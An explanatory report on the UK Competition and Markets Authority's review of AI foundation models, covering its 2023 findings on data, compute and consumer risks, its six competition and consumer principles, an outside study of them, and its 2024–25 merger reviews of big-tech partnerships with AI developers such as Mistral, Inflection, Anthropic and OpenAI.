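# The UK competition authority's review of AI foundation models and its six principles

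## Why the CMA reviewed foundation models and what it found in 2023

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is the United Kingdom's main competition and consumer protection authority. It enforces the law against cartels and other anti-competitive conduct, reviews mergers, and acts against businesses that treat consumers unfairly. In May 2023 it began a review of foundation models, the large AI models behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. The review led to a set of principles for the firms that make and use these models. The CMA proposed seven principles in September 2023 and published a final version with six in April 2024.

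A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on a very large body of data and can be adapted to many tasks. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the developer breaks text, images or other data into small units called tokens, and a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until they capture how the tokens relate to one another. Many developers then fine-tune the model on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset to make it, for example, better at legal drafting or less likely to produce harmful answers. The finished model also uses computing power every time someone sends it a question.

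The value chain is the series of steps from inputs (chips, computing power, data, expertise) through building the model to releasing it and using it in products. Developers build foundation models and deployers put them into products or services, though the same firm can do both. In 2023 Google developed PaLM 2, used it in its own chatbot, Bard, and sold access to it to other businesses, some of which might compete with Google. Many of the CMA's worries concern firms that, like Google, operate at several stages of the chain.

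### The white paper and the CMA's remit

In March 2023 the UK government published a white paper on AI regulation. It relied on existing laws and regulators, at first without any new statutory duty, and asked the regulators to apply five principles in their own fields: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. The CMA announced its review on 4 May 2023 as part of its response. The launch document, *AI Foundation Models* (2023), set three themes: competition in developing the models, the models' effect on competition in other markets, and consumer protection.

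The white paper prompted the review, but it was probably not the only cause. In a press release that September, the CMA (2023) said it had already made foundation models a priority in its 2022 scan of important future technologies.

The CMA planned to use the findings to inform its part in the government's AI policy, including any recommendations to government and guidance to businesses, and to decide which issues deserved further work. The launch document cites no statutory power for the review, but such work would normally fall under section 5 of the Enterprise Act 2002, which gives the CMA a general function of gathering information. Under that function the CMA can publish findings and propose principles, but to fine a firm, block a deal or order anyone to change their conduct, it has to open a separate case under competition, merger or consumer law, or a formal market investigation, and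 meet the relevant legal tests.

The CMA did not plan to examine artificial general intelligence, effects on jobs, or compliance with copyright and data protection law, all of which it thought other bodies were better placed to handle. It also did not plan to assess the supply of advanced chips in detail, which is an awkward omission because chips turned out to be one of the scarcest inputs it found.

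The CMA published its full report, *AI Foundation Models*, on 18 September 2023. It had engaged with more than 70 stakeholders, including developers, deployers, consumer groups and academics, and read the public research. Using data from Stanford University, it counted 160 known foundation models. Anyone could freely obtain 68 of them, the organisations that made them kept 60 in-house, and most of the rest were available on limited terms, such as paid online access. Google and DeepMind, which belong to the same group, accounted for 51 of the 160.

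The number of foundation models is a weak guide to market power. Many of the models were demonstrations that earned no revenue, and some were already obsolete. The CMA found no systematic figures on users, usage or revenue that would have shown which models led the market.

### What a new developer needs

The CMA expected large benefits from the technology. It also warned that weak competition could harm people and businesses, and that in the longer term a handful of firms might gain or entrench market power. *CMA Publishes Initial Report on AI Foundation Models* (2023), by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, quotes this warning.

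**Data.** In 2023 most pre-training data came from the public web, which helped newcomers. Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI had pre-trained LLaMA, GPT-3 and Stable Diffusion entirely on freely available sources. But researchers had estimated that developers could run out of high-quality public text within three years, and some stakeholders told the CMA that they already saw sharply diminishing returns from adding more. Reddit, Twitter and Stack Overflow were also reportedly raising the prices they charged for their data.

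Search companies may have an advantage in gathering and filtering web data. Websites that want to appear in search results are less likely to block a search engine's crawler, and the search index helps to separate useful pages from junk. One stakeholder estimated that cleaning ordinary web data to the same standard would cost tens of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning data raised less concern. Specialist suppliers sold it for tens of millions of dollars, which some stakeholders thought a well-funded start-up could afford.

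**Compute.** Meta trained the largest version of LLaMA on 2,048 Nvidia A100 chips for 21 days, at an estimated cost of about $4 million. OpenAI reportedly spent more than $100 million developing GPT-4. Nvidia was the main supplier of AI chips, which were scarce. Few developers could afford their own data centres, so most rented from cloud providers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They could pay on-demand rates with no guarantee of supply, or reserve capacity for one or three years, sometimes with a wait of six to nine months. They could also form a partnership with a cloud provider, which brought lower prices and a better place in the queue.

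Only a few firms had secured a partnership, which some stakeholders called necessary or "critically important". This is probably the report's best-supported concern about market entry, because access was already unequal and the firms that controlled it were developing their own models.

Expertise in pre-training large models comes mostly from doing it, and few organisations outside industry had the necessary hardware. Industry hired 65% of new AI PhDs in 2021, up from 41% in 2011. Large firms could offer high salaries or retrain their own software engineers. But nobody complained to the CMA about contracts that stopped staff from moving to a rival.

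A lack of funding was not yet keeping newcomers out of the market. The French start-up Mistral AI raised $113 million four weeks after it was founded, and Cohere and Adept had each raised more than $400 million. However, the two best-known start-ups had taken money from potential competitors, OpenAI from Microsoft and Anthropic from Google. The CMA was uncertain about the long-term effect of this funding.

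Open-source models lower the barrier to entry because a newcomer can start from someone else's pre-trained model and skip the most expensive step. Researchers fine-tuned the chatbots Vicuna, Alpaca and Koala from LLaMA for $300, $600 and $100 respectively. Vicuna's developers claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality, a figure to treat with caution because the field had no agreed way to measure quality. Newcomers who take this approach depend on whoever releases the original model. Meta at first allowed only research uses of LLaMA. It opened LLaMA 2 to commercial use, but not for companies with more than 700 million monthly users, and it restricted using the model's output to improve other models.

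### Six open questions about development

Whether these inputs would shut newcomers out depended, in the CMA's analysis, on six questions that nobody could answer in 2023.

| Question | Better outcome | Worse outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will developers need proprietary data? | New methods get more out of less data, or data owners sell to all developers on fair terms | Only a few firms, thanks to their other digital businesses, can reach the most useful data |
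| Will models keep getting larger? | Efficient smaller models keep up | An arms race leaves development to firms that already have the compute |
| Will models become highly general? | Specialised models keep their edge, and many organisations make their own | A few general models meet most needs, and developers have less reason to innovate |
| Do developers need cutting-edge performance to compete? | Cheaper models are good enough for many uses and put pressure on the leaders | Most customers want the best model, and only a few firms can make it |
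| Will large technology firms and first movers have an advantage? | Later entrants learn from early mistakes and catch up with the help of open models | Scale, shared resources and user feedback give the largest firms a lead that others cannot close |
| Will open-source models remain important? | Developers keep releasing strong models on usable licences | Funding dries up, licences tighten, or owners close their models once they have attracted users |

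Larger models are a problem for competition mainly if customers insist on the best performance and size is the main way to get it, and both conditions must hold. In 2023 the evidence on the second was mixed. Researchers had found "scaling laws", a regular improvement in performance as developers added parameters, data and compute. But one team had beaten a 280-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one by training the smaller model on more data. Developers could also train a small model to imitate a large one, a method called distillation. The small model is cheaper to run, but somebody still has to pay for the large one first.

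The value of owning proprietary data depended partly on court rulings. Getty Images was suing Stability AI, and two authors were suing OpenAI, over the use of their work in training. If the rights holders won, training data could become scarcer or more expensive, which would help firms that already owned a lot of it.

Stakeholders disagreed about whether user feedback gives large firms an advantage. In many digital markets, a service improves as more people use it, which adds to the leader's advantage. One stakeholder argued that foundation models are different because a model's performance is essentially fixed once training ends. Staff also had to check feedback by hand before using it to train the next version, which limited how much they could use. But a company with a large user base told the CMA that it had not yet seen diminishing returns from such data. The CMA also raised the possibility,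 which it called speculative, that models useful for writing code would help their owners build better models.

### Competition in other markets

The second part of the report concerns the businesses that use foundation models, which had plenty of choice in 2023. The CMA cited Boston Consulting Group's estimates that creating a new cutting-edge model cost $50 million to $90 million or more, fine-tuning an existing model on complex private data cost from $1 million to over $10 million, and adapting one for a related task cost $10,000 to $100,000. A firm could also pay to send queries to someone else's model. Stakeholders said that switching between suppliers was fairly easy, and the CMA considered ease of switching one of the most important drivers of competition.

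In search, for example, ChatGPT might disrupt Google's long-standing position by answering questions directly, or Google might strengthen that position by adding the same ability to its own search engine. One stakeholder argued that Google's control of default settings and its data would remain advantages that rivals could not match. In office software, Microsoft, Google, Adobe and Slack were adding AI features to products that already had users, which start-ups lacked.

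The CMA's main concern was with suppliers that compete with their own customers. A firm that sells both access to its model and an application that runs on it could withhold the model from rival applications or offer them a worse version. It would have a financial incentive to do this only if the extra profit from dominating the application market exceeded the lost income from selling access. Firms were still working out how to charge for AI in 2023, so the CMA could not say whether they would have this incentive.

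Consumers might also find it hard to switch services. An assistant that has learned someone's writing style and can access their documents is hard to leave if they cannot take that history elsewhere. The CMA considered a market in which people could move their data and choose freely among services better than one made up of a few closed ecosystems. It heard mixed views on how likely such problems were and reached no conclusion.

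### What consumers experience

The CMA had more evidence about risks to consumers, because some of the problems had already appeared. Models produce fluent but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. In one test, ChatGPT made up unverifiable information in response to an estimated 11.4% of user queries. In another, researchers asked GPT-4 to summarise medical notes, and its summary included a body mass index that was not in the notes. Stakeholders also expected fraudsters to use the models for fake reviews and more convincing scam emails.

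In a Deloitte survey in the UK, 26% of respondents had used generative AI, and 43% of those users believed that it always gave factually correct answers. Warnings about errors may not be enough, since people tend to rely on automated advice even after being told of its limits. OpenAI had also observed that users trust a model more as it becomes more truthful, so they may check less often for the errors that remain.

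The Consumer Rights Act 2015 already covered part of the problem. It requires a business that sells digital content to a consumer to ensure that the content is of satisfactory quality, fit for purpose and as described. This duty applies even if another company developed the model, and the business cannot use contract terms to escape it. It is harder to decide who should answer for a fault when one company trained the model, another adapted it and a third put it in an app. The CMA described a better outcome, in which people know when they are dealing with AI and can get redress from the responsible firm, and a worse one, in which nobody is accountable, firms have little reason to reduce errors, and consumers lose trust in the technology.

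### Too little evidence, or too little action?

Critics of the report could argue that the CMA gave no evidence for the outcomes it feared or, conversely, that it could have gone further.

The first objection is largely right about the future. The CMA had already acknowledged in a footnote that its outcomes were "necessarily stylised" and that it did not claim any of them would come about. The objection is weaker against the report's account of conditions in 2023. The cost of compute, the shortage of chips and the small number of cloud partnerships were facts, although much of the detail came from unnamed stakeholders whose interests readers cannot weigh.

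The CMA chose not to wait because of how earlier technology markets had developed. In the foreword to the launch document, its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, and its chair, Marcus Bokkerink, recalled that the internet and the smartphone had both brought a burst of new companies. They warned that without clear conditions for competition, such periods can end in concentrated market power. If they are right, an authority that waits for proof of harm may get it only when the market is already hard to reopen. This argument is a stronger case for an early review than for binding rules based on the evidence available in 2023, and the CMA proposed no such rules.

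## What the principles ask of firms

The CMA responded to these concerns with voluntary principles for developers and deployers. Its September 2023 press release, *Proposed principles to guide competitive AI markets and protect consumers*, listed seven: access, diversity, choice, flexibility, fair dealing, transparency and accountability. The CMA then met more than 30 stakeholders about the principles, held a workshop for 45 people from civil society and universities, and spoke to about 20 stakeholders in a final round in 2024. The CMA's *AI Foundation Models Technical update report* (2024) contains the six final principles and the reasons for the changes.

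Almost all stakeholders thought the principles covered the right subjects. Some wanted to know which principles applied to which stage of the value chain and how they would work in practice. Others pointed out that words such as "open" and "interoperability" mean different things in different contexts.

| Principle | One-line version, September 2023 | Main points, April 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
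| Access | Developers can readily get key inputs | Developers can get data, compute, expertise and funding, and newcomers can challenge early movers |
| Diversity | A lasting range of business models, both open and closed | A lasting range of business models and of model types |
| Choice | Businesses have enough options to decide how to use models | Businesses and consumers have enough options, can switch or use several services, and can move their data |
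| Flexibility | Users can switch models or use several | Now part of choice |
| Fair dealing | No anti-competitive conduct, such as self-preferencing, tying or bundling | The same, and firms do not use partnerships or vertical integration to escape competition |
| Transparency | Consumers and businesses know the risks and limits of AI-generated content | Developers inform deployers, and deployers inform users, including about when they are using AI |
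| Accountability | Developers and deployers answer for what their models tell consumers | Each firm takes responsibility for what it controls and gives others the information they need |

The CMA merged flexibility into choice because both were meant to let people decide how they develop, release and use models. Little was lost, since the choice principle now includes the right to switch.

The references to partnerships and vertical integration (one company operating at several stages of the value chain) matter more. In the final text, the access, diversity and choice principles all include the condition that powerful partnerships and integrated firms do not reduce others' ability to compete, and the fair dealing principle has a similar clause. By April 2024 the CMA was much more worried about the ties between large technology firms and AI developers.

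### Access

The access principle concerns firms' motives for withholding inputs as well as the scarcity of those inputs. A company that rents out computing power or owns a large store of data may also run a search engine or sell office software. AI could disrupt those businesses, which gives the company a reason to withhold computing power or data from challengers. The CMA would be concerned if a firm restricted access to protect itself from competition, or used a partnership or its presence at several stages of the supply chain to weaken rivals.

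Stakeholders said that the cost of AI chips was limiting the research some developers could do. Top engineers also chose employers partly for their computing resources. Some stakeholders feared that large firms would use their money and bargaining power to sign exclusive deals for data. The CMA had found no single source of data that every developer needed, but thought that one could emerge. New legal limits on collecting web data could also favour developers that had already trained their models on it.

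Under the principle, firms should be able to get these inputs without "undue restriction", but the CMA did not define "undue". When chips are scarce, a cloud provider has to turn some customers away, and it may have ordinary commercial reasons to serve the largest first. An outsider would struggle to tell whether the provider put a start-up last because it is small or because it is a competitor.

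### Diversity

The CMA wants the market to offer large and small models, general and specialised ones, open and closed ones, and different ways of paying for them. Without this range, a few firms could end up doing most of the development, and businesses might have to pay for a more powerful model than they need. Some stakeholders thought the existing range was good and likely to last. They also asked policymakers to treat openness as a spectrum, since a developer can release any combination of a model's parameters, code and training data.

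The main worry was still that open developers would close their models once they had attracted users, which the US Federal Trade Commission had called "open first, closed later". The French developer Mistral AI released its first models openly in 2023 but put its newest ones under paid commercial licences in 2024. But 52 of the models that Stanford University had recorded since September 2023 were open, and 21 were closed or limited. The number of open models may be less important than who makes them, because many of the most capable came from large or very well-funded companies, which could later decide to close them.

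It is hard to say what conduct would breach this principle. The CMA would be concerned if powerful partnerships or integrated firms steered the market away from diversity, or if firms with new approaches could not compete. But it also accepted that developers should profit from their investment, so an open developer that keeps its next model closed has not obviously done anything wrong. If all the main open developers did the same, the market would lose its diversity even though no firm had clearly breached the principle.

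### Choice

Diversity is of little use to customers who cannot leave their current supplier. Under the choice principle, businesses and consumers should be able to switch, use several services at once, and take their data with them. The CMA would object if powerful firms used their position in other markets to distort this choice. It also warned against contracts or technical barriers that restrict switching and designs that push people towards one option.

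Most stakeholders the CMA asked had never switched providers, so there was little evidence on how easy switching is. Some worried about exclusivity clauses. One thought the cost was manageable and comparable to that of changing other hardware or software. Copyright could also influence the choice of supplier. Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had promised to cover customers' liability for copyright infringement, and stakeholders said not every developer could afford to do this.

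Several stakeholders doubted that models could be made interoperable. Developers build them with different architectures and data, and technical standards were still at an early stage. The largest firms might also write the standards to suit themselves. The CMA acknowledged these difficulties and accepted that switching would always have some cost.

The final text avoids part of this problem because it refers to interoperable *services*. A customer could move documents and saved conversations from one assistant to another even if the underlying models shared no internal design. This goal is more modest and probably more realistic. Achieving it would not remove all the work of switching, since a business might still have to rewrite its instructions and repeat its tests for the new model.

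### Fair dealing

Fair dealing covers three practices in particular. Self-preferencing means favouring one's own product on a platform one controls, tying means making one product a condition of buying another, and bundling means selling products together. The CMA fears that such practices could push customers towards a worse AI product because it comes with something they already use, which would make businesses less willing to invest in better ones.

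Stakeholders supported this principle, and nobody asked the CMA to revise it. This may be because the wording prohibits only "anti-competitive" versions of these practices, without settling which versions those are. An AI assistant built into a word processor may be convenient for users but also bad for rival assistants. To decide whether the firm bundling them has broken the law, the CMA would have to examine the firm's market power and the effects of its conduct.

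### Transparency

Under the transparency principle, developers tell deployers about a model's capabilities and risks, and deployers give users the information they need to make an informed choice. If firms don't pass this information on, a deployer may put a model into a product without understanding its weaknesses, and users may rely on answers they should check.

Stakeholders disagreed about how often users need to be told that they are dealing with AI. Some wanted disclosure whenever people interact with it. Others thought it depended on the product and on whether the use of AI was already obvious. One argued that someone who knowingly signed up for an AI product does not need continual reminders, which take up space and make the service clumsy. Under the final principle, deployers must be clear about when a service uses a foundation model, but the CMA did not say how often they should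 repeat this.

The evidence does not settle the dispute. In a 2023 index by Stanford researchers, deployers scored 85% on average for making clear to users that they were dealing with AI. But in a survey by the Office for National Statistics, only 17% of UK adults said they could often recognise when they were using AI. The survey covered AI in general, much of which people do not see, so it does not show that chatbot users are confused. Labels also fail once people copy AI-generated content and share it elsewhere. Watermarks could help, but they had no universal standard, and researchers had shown that people could remove or fake them.

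Some deployers said that to meet their legal duties, they needed to know how developers had trained and tested a model. Competition encourages developers to publish good test results, but the CMA heard that they were under less pressure to disclose weaknesses.

### Accountability

*UK Antitrust Regulator Outlines Guiding Principles for AI Foundation Model Market* (2023), by the law firm Cooley, treats accountability as the overarching principle that supports the others. Accountability addresses what researchers call the "many hands" problem, described above, of deciding who should answer for a fault when several companies contributed to the product.

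The CMA's solution is for each firm to take responsibility for what it controls and act to protect consumers. A firm that denied responsibility for its own part would breach the principle. In its April 2024 update paper, the CMA said some businesses had already denied responsibility for what AI tools on their websites told customers. It cited Air Canada, which was held responsible for bad advice from its chatbot.

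Developers pointed to their existing precautions, such as red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Some stakeholders wanted users who misuse models to be accountable too. The CMA agreed that these users may be accountable, but said firms should expect misuse and design for it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, thought firms would not share enough information voluntarily and that regulators should require them to share more.

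The CMA described three cases to show how responsibility depends on the structure of the value chain. Suppose a self-employed woman pays for a tax app that tells her that her online return is due on 31 March. The deadline is actually 31 January, and she has to pay a penalty.

1. **An integrated firm.** One company trained the model and sells the app. It knows what data it used, how it adapted the model for tax questions and what users have complained about. It can investigate the error itself, and there is nobody else to blame.
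2. **Access through a paid interface.** The app company sends questions to another firm's model through an application programming interface (API). The developer understands the original training and controls access, but knows less about the tax documents that the app company added, or how the app uses the answers. The app company knows these things but depends on the developer for information about the original training. If it added an out-of-date document, the error is its responsibility. If the model often confuses dates and the developer knew but did not say so, the developer has also failed to meet the principle.
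3. **An open-source model.** The app company downloads a model, modifies it and runs it on its own computers. The developer can publish information about the training and known weaknesses, but has little control over what happens next. It should answer for the model it released and the accuracy of that information. The app company should answer for its changes and for testing whether the model is suitable for tax advice.

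Under the consumer law described above, the customer can normally complain to the business that sold her the app without working out which of these cases applies. The principle matters more for what happens afterwards between the two companies, much of which will depend on their contract.

Stakeholders disagreed about whether open or closed models make accountability easier. One developer said the owner of a closed model can monitor its use and add several layers of protection, while someone who downloads an open model can remove the safeguards. Another stakeholder replied that published documentation lets many more people find and report faults. Both may be right, since the first argument is mostly about misuse and the second about errors.

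### Are the principles binding?

The CMA "urged" firms to align their practices with the principles, and a firm that declines faces no penalty for that alone. But some conduct that goes against the principles is already unlawful. The Competition Act 1998 prohibits anti-competitive agreements and the abuse of a dominant position, which covers much of the fair dealing principle and could cover some refusals to supply an important input. Consumer law prohibits misleading commercial practices, which overlaps with the transparency and accountability principles. The diversity principle has no close legal equivalent, as no law requires a market to have a certain number of open models.

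Consumer law can also apply to companies that never deal with the public. In its first report, the CMA cited a case against Scottish and Southern Energy, in which a court held a parent company liable because it had helped to write a misleading sales script for its subsidiary's staff. A model developer could similarly be liable if its conduct is directly connected with sales to consumers, depending on the facts.

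In 2023 the CMA said that the principles would inform its approach under what became the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 (DMCC Act). The Act lets the CMA designate a firm with entrenched power in a digital activity as having strategic market status, and then set binding rules for it. The principles could affect which firms the CMA chooses to investigate, but it would still have to meet the usual legal tests. The law firm Sidley Austin's warning that firms that ignored the principles were likely to face enforcement and a greater chance of designation therefore seems too strong.

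### The case for and against voluntary principles

The title of the law firm Linklaters' note on the first report, *Carrot beats stick*, sums up the choice between persuasion and punishment. The main argument for persuasion is speed. The CMA published draft principles less than five months after it began its review, and revised them seven months later as its concerns changed. Firms could take the principles into account while still designing products and negotiating contracts. The CMA was also worried that burdensome rules would favour large companies, which can more easily afford to comply.

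The case against the principles is that nobody can tell whether they work. Words such as "sufficient", "powerful" and "undue" are open to interpretation, and the CMA did not set thresholds or require firms to report on their compliance. It had promised an update on how firms had received and adopted the principles, but the 2024 reports contain many reactions and no ratings of individual firms. Voluntary principles are also weakest in the most serious cases, because a firm that profits from excluding its rivals has little reason to stop when asked.

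These objections are stronger against the competition principles than against transparency and accountability, because a deployer cannot make the market diverse on its own. It can, however, choose to label its chatbot or test it more carefully, and it may gain customers' trust by doing so.

### The Open Loop study

The most detailed outside test of the principles comes from Open Loop, a policy research programme run by Meta, one of the six large technology firms the CMA was worried about. Open Loop published the study in February 2025 with the consultancy Accenture as its research partner. The 14 participating organisations all operated in the UK and ranged from start-ups to multinationals and public bodies, including North Yorkshire Council. Between September and October 2024 they completed a 20-question survey and took part in hour-long interviews. Open Loop also consulted outside experts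 and held an event with participants, the CMA and government officials.

Few participants knew the principles well. At the start, 36% had little or no knowledge of them, 43% were "somewhat familiar" and 21% reported general familiarity. Even Accenture's foreword refers to seven principles, though the CMA had reduced them to six ten months earlier.

Open Loop asked whether each principle was clear, whether a business could act on it, and whether it would achieve its purpose. Most of the principles scored well on clarity, but only two organisations (14% of respondents) thought they could act on the access principle, and four thought they could act on fair dealing. Participants did not know how much access or transparency was enough, or which firms the access principle applied to. They also confused diversity with choice, and some suggested renaming choice to make clear that it was about interoperability.

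The low score for access may reflect the sample more than the principle. Most participants built applications, adapted other firms' models or simply used them. They did not control the supply of chips or large stores of data, so they could do little to give others access. A survey of cloud providers and leading developers would be a better test, though those firms might have reasons to call the principle unclear. With only 14 organisations reporting on themselves, the percentages are at best a rough guide, as Open Loop acknowledged.

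Open Loop made eight recommendations to the CMA:

- Give guidance on what developers and deployers should disclose, with templates.
- Help businesses get data, funding and skilled staff.
- Encourage the use of open-source models.
- Explain which partnerships and mergers cause concern, and review partnerships faster.
- Make it easier to move data and models between cloud providers.
- Raise awareness of the principles.
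- Publish a glossary and clearer definitions.
- Write guidance for each role in the value chain and for particular sectors, and explain how the principles relate to the CMA's enforcement tools.

Meta could benefit from two of these recommendations, official support for open models and quicker reviews, because it releases its Llama models openly and has partnerships of its own. This is a reason for caution about those two, but not for dismissing the study. The requests for definitions and practical examples match what the CMA had already heard from its stakeholders. Participants also wanted enforcement, especially on transparency and interoperability, and this is less obviously convenient for Meta. Many worried, though, that the cost of compliance would fall hardest on smaller companies.

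## The 2024 warning about partnerships and the merger reviews that tested it

On 11 April 2024 the CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, told competition lawyers in Washington that her staff had been "curious" when they started the review and now had "real concerns" (*Opening remarks at the American Bar Association (ABA) Chair’s Showcase*).

Stanford had counted more than 330 foundation models, and Google and Anthropic both claimed that their latest releases matched or beat OpenAI's GPT-4. But the CMA feared that this competition would not last. In the update paper it published on the day of the speech, it said that a few large technology firms, which already had market power elsewhere, were becoming active at almost every stage of the value chain.

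Cardell had already cited the history of digital markets as a reason to review AI early. She now went further, saying competition authorities could "almost certainly" have responded faster to the rise of the large digital platforms.

### The three risks

The CMA's argument depends on large firms having both the ability and the incentive to hold back competitors. They have the ability if they control something AI companies need, and the incentive if AI could take customers from their existing businesses or help them win new ones.

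**Control of inputs.** The access principle addresses the risk that a cloud provider might withhold computing power from a competitor to protect its search engine, its office software, or its own or its partners' models. The CMA saw some signs that the supply of chips was becoming more diverse, as Intel, AMD and the cloud providers were releasing or planning AI chips.

Skilled staff are also an input. OpenAI had reportedly offered Google researchers up to $10 million a year, and Google had responded with large grants of stock. Cardell accepted that firms may compete for staff and some concentration of inputs was perhaps inevitable. But she worried that challengers might become unable to hire anyone with the necessary skills, and that a large firm might hire so many people from a start-up that the result resembled a takeover.

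**Control of routes to customers.** Most people will probably access AI through a phone, search engine or office program they already use. The owner of that product can preinstall its own assistant or make it work better than a rival's, and has a reason to, because an independent assistant could draw users away. The CMA also described a feedback loop in which exclusive access to a good model makes a product more popular, and the extra users generate data for improving the next model. It accepted that built-in AI, such as Microsoft's Copilot in Office and Windows, can benefit users.

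By partnering with a developer, a large firm can gain some of the advantages of having the best model without building it. Developers need computing power and customers, so a firm that can supply both has a strong bargaining position. The firm may also prefer to have a promising developer as a partner rather than a competitor. The CMA feared that incumbents would use partnerships to "quash competitive threats", even when it was unclear whether those threats would materialise.

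These risks could reinforce one another, since a firm with a stake in a developer has more reason to favour it when supplying chips or choosing a default assistant. The CMA showed that some firms were in a position to exclude rivals, but it did not show that they had done so.

### What the count of 90 partnerships means

The CMA said it had found an "interconnected web" of more than 90 partnerships involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. According to its technical report, the CMA searched public sources for partnerships formed since 2019 between these six firms and companies that develop models, use them in products, or supply data or software tools for them.

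It counted any relationship that one of the firms had publicly described as a partnership or collaboration, as well as cash investments. Most did not appear to involve a stake of 50% or more. The partnerships varied widely:

- **Compute:** Microsoft supplied OpenAI, and both Amazon and Google supplied Anthropic.
- **Data:** Google had a deal with Reddit, and Meta had one with Shutterstock.
- **Distribution:** Amazon listed Cohere's models on its cloud platform, and Google listed Mistral's.
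- **Start-up support:** Meta ran a programme with Hugging Face and the cloud company Scaleway.
- **Investment:** Microsoft and Nvidia both put money into Inflection, a chatbot developer.

The CMA left Apple's investments out of its mapping because it could not confirm that they concerned foundation models. The mapping was not exhaustive and could include deals that firms had announced but not completed.

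The count is good evidence that ties to the largest firms were common, and that several of these firms often had ties to the same developer. It is a poor measure of power, because it gives a marketplace listing the same weight as a multi-billion-dollar investment. Overlapping ties are also ambiguous. Mistral's links with Microsoft, Google and Amazon could mean that the large firms were surrounding it, or that it had avoided depending on any of them.

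The CMA acknowledged that partnerships can help developers get scarce inputs and bring their models to market sooner, and may even be essential to the success of independent developers. It therefore said that each partnership needed its own assessment, and listed four factors that would increase its concern:

1. Either party already has power over an input that is critical for developing models.
2. Some or all of the models involved are highly capable and have significant potential.
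3. Either party already has power in markets where firms use, or could use, the models.
4. Either party gains influence over how the other develops or uses models, especially if they exchange information and their interests become aligned.

The CMA also said it would make more use of merger control. Cardell said some of the deals were so complex and opaque that the CMA might need its merger powers just to understand them. She added that a deal could be harmful even if merger law did not cover it, and that firms might have structured some deals to avoid the rules.

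### When a partnership counts as a merger

The four factors help the CMA decide which deals to examine, but they have no legal force. To act against a deal under the Enterprise Act 2002, the CMA must establish that there is a "relevant merger situation", which in 2024 had three conditions.

First, two enterprises must "cease to be distinct", meaning that they come under common ownership or control. The law recognises three levels of control. The lowest is *material influence*, the ability to significantly influence a company's commercial policy. The next is *de facto control*, the ability to determine that policy in practice. The highest is a controlling interest, such as a majority of the votes. The law firm Macfarlanes notes that an investor that moves up a level can create a new merger situation.

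Second, the deal must be large enough. Either the target's UK turnover must exceed £70 million, or the two businesses must together supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK and the deal must increase that share.

Third, the CMA normally has four months to refer the deal for an in-depth investigation, starting when the deal is completed or when the facts become public, whichever is later.

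Even then, the CMA can refer the deal only if it sees a realistic prospect of a substantial lessening of competition. It reviewed five AI deals under these rules and referred none.

| Deal | Decision | Did control change? | Was the deal large enough? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft and Mistral | 17 May 2024 | No, Microsoft had no material influence | Undecided | Not a merger |
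| Microsoft and Inflection | 4 September 2024 | Yes, Microsoft acquired part of Inflection's business | Yes, by share of supply | A merger, cleared |
| Amazon and Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | Undecided | No | Not a merger |
| Alphabet and Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | No, Google had no material influence | Not by turnover | Not a merger |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | No, Microsoft had material influence from 2019 but not de facto control | Undecided | Not a merger |

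### The four reviews of 2024

Mistral was the easiest case. Microsoft had bought €15 million of bonds that could convert into a stake of less than 1%, with no board seat and no special voting rights. Mistral had agreed to use Microsoft's cloud and to offer its models there, but it got most of its computing power elsewhere and was free to sell through Amazon and others.

The case matters more for the test the CMA applied, set out in *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024). A contract to supply compute or distribute models can confer material influence if it makes the developer so dependent on the other firm that the firm can influence the developer's commercial policy. Exclusivity or a right to veto the developer's plans would be signs of material influence. The CMA had previously tested the limits of material influence mainly on minority shareholdings, according to the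 law firm Weil, and the AI cases let it consider contracts.

MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers* criticised this test as so vague that it could cast suspicion on almost any large technology company's investment in an AI developer, and might deter investors. The criticism is partly fair, because the CMA did not say how much dependency is too much. But Microsoft's deal with Mistral passed without difficulty, about seven weeks after the CMA sent Microsoft an enquiry letter.

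In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's staff, including two of its founders, and paid for a non-exclusive licence to its technology. It also paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring. The deal did not look like a merger, and Microsoft argued that it had only recruited people on the open market and that Inflection still owned its products and its chatbot, Pi.

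The CMA rejected this argument in *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). Legally, an enterprise is all or part of a business's activities, and the team had continued its work on consumer AI inside Microsoft. Microsoft had gained a group with shared projects and know-how, which it could not have assembled by hiring the same number of people who had not worked together. The CMA thought acquiring the team and its know-how was enough to make the deal a merger, even without the licence.

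The deal met the share test partly because the CMA counted ChatGPT as a Microsoft product, on the grounds that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. Together the two companies had more than 25% of UK visits to chatbot websites, and Inflection added less than five percentage points. The CMA cleared the deal because Pi, Inflection's chatbot, had few users and had struggled to keep them. Competitors did not see Pi's focus on emotional intelligence as a threat and could easily have copied its features.

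Amazon's partnership with Anthropic was much larger. Amazon had invested $4 billion, convertible into non-voting shares, and had become Anthropic's main cloud provider for certain workloads. It also had the right to advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues. However, Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million, and the two firms' combined share was below 25% under every market definition the CMA tried. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) therefore left open whether Amazon had material influence.

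Google's deal with Anthropic had similar features, including non-voting shares, convertible debt, cloud services and advisory input, according to TechRepublic's *CMA Clears Alphabet-Anthropic Deal of Competition Risks*. This time the CMA did decide the question of influence, and found that Google had no material influence over Anthropic. Anthropic's UK turnover was again too low, the East Anglian Daily Times reported.

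### Microsoft and OpenAI

The findings in the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) show that the partnership raised all four concerns on the CMA's list.

Microsoft had power over compute, an essential input. It was one of the largest cloud providers in the UK and had for years been OpenAI's exclusive supplier. Cloud customers in a CMA survey considered OpenAI's models the best available. Microsoft also had strong positions in office software and desktop operating systems, where it was using those models in Copilot. It could therefore have an interest in denying them to competing cloud providers and software companies.

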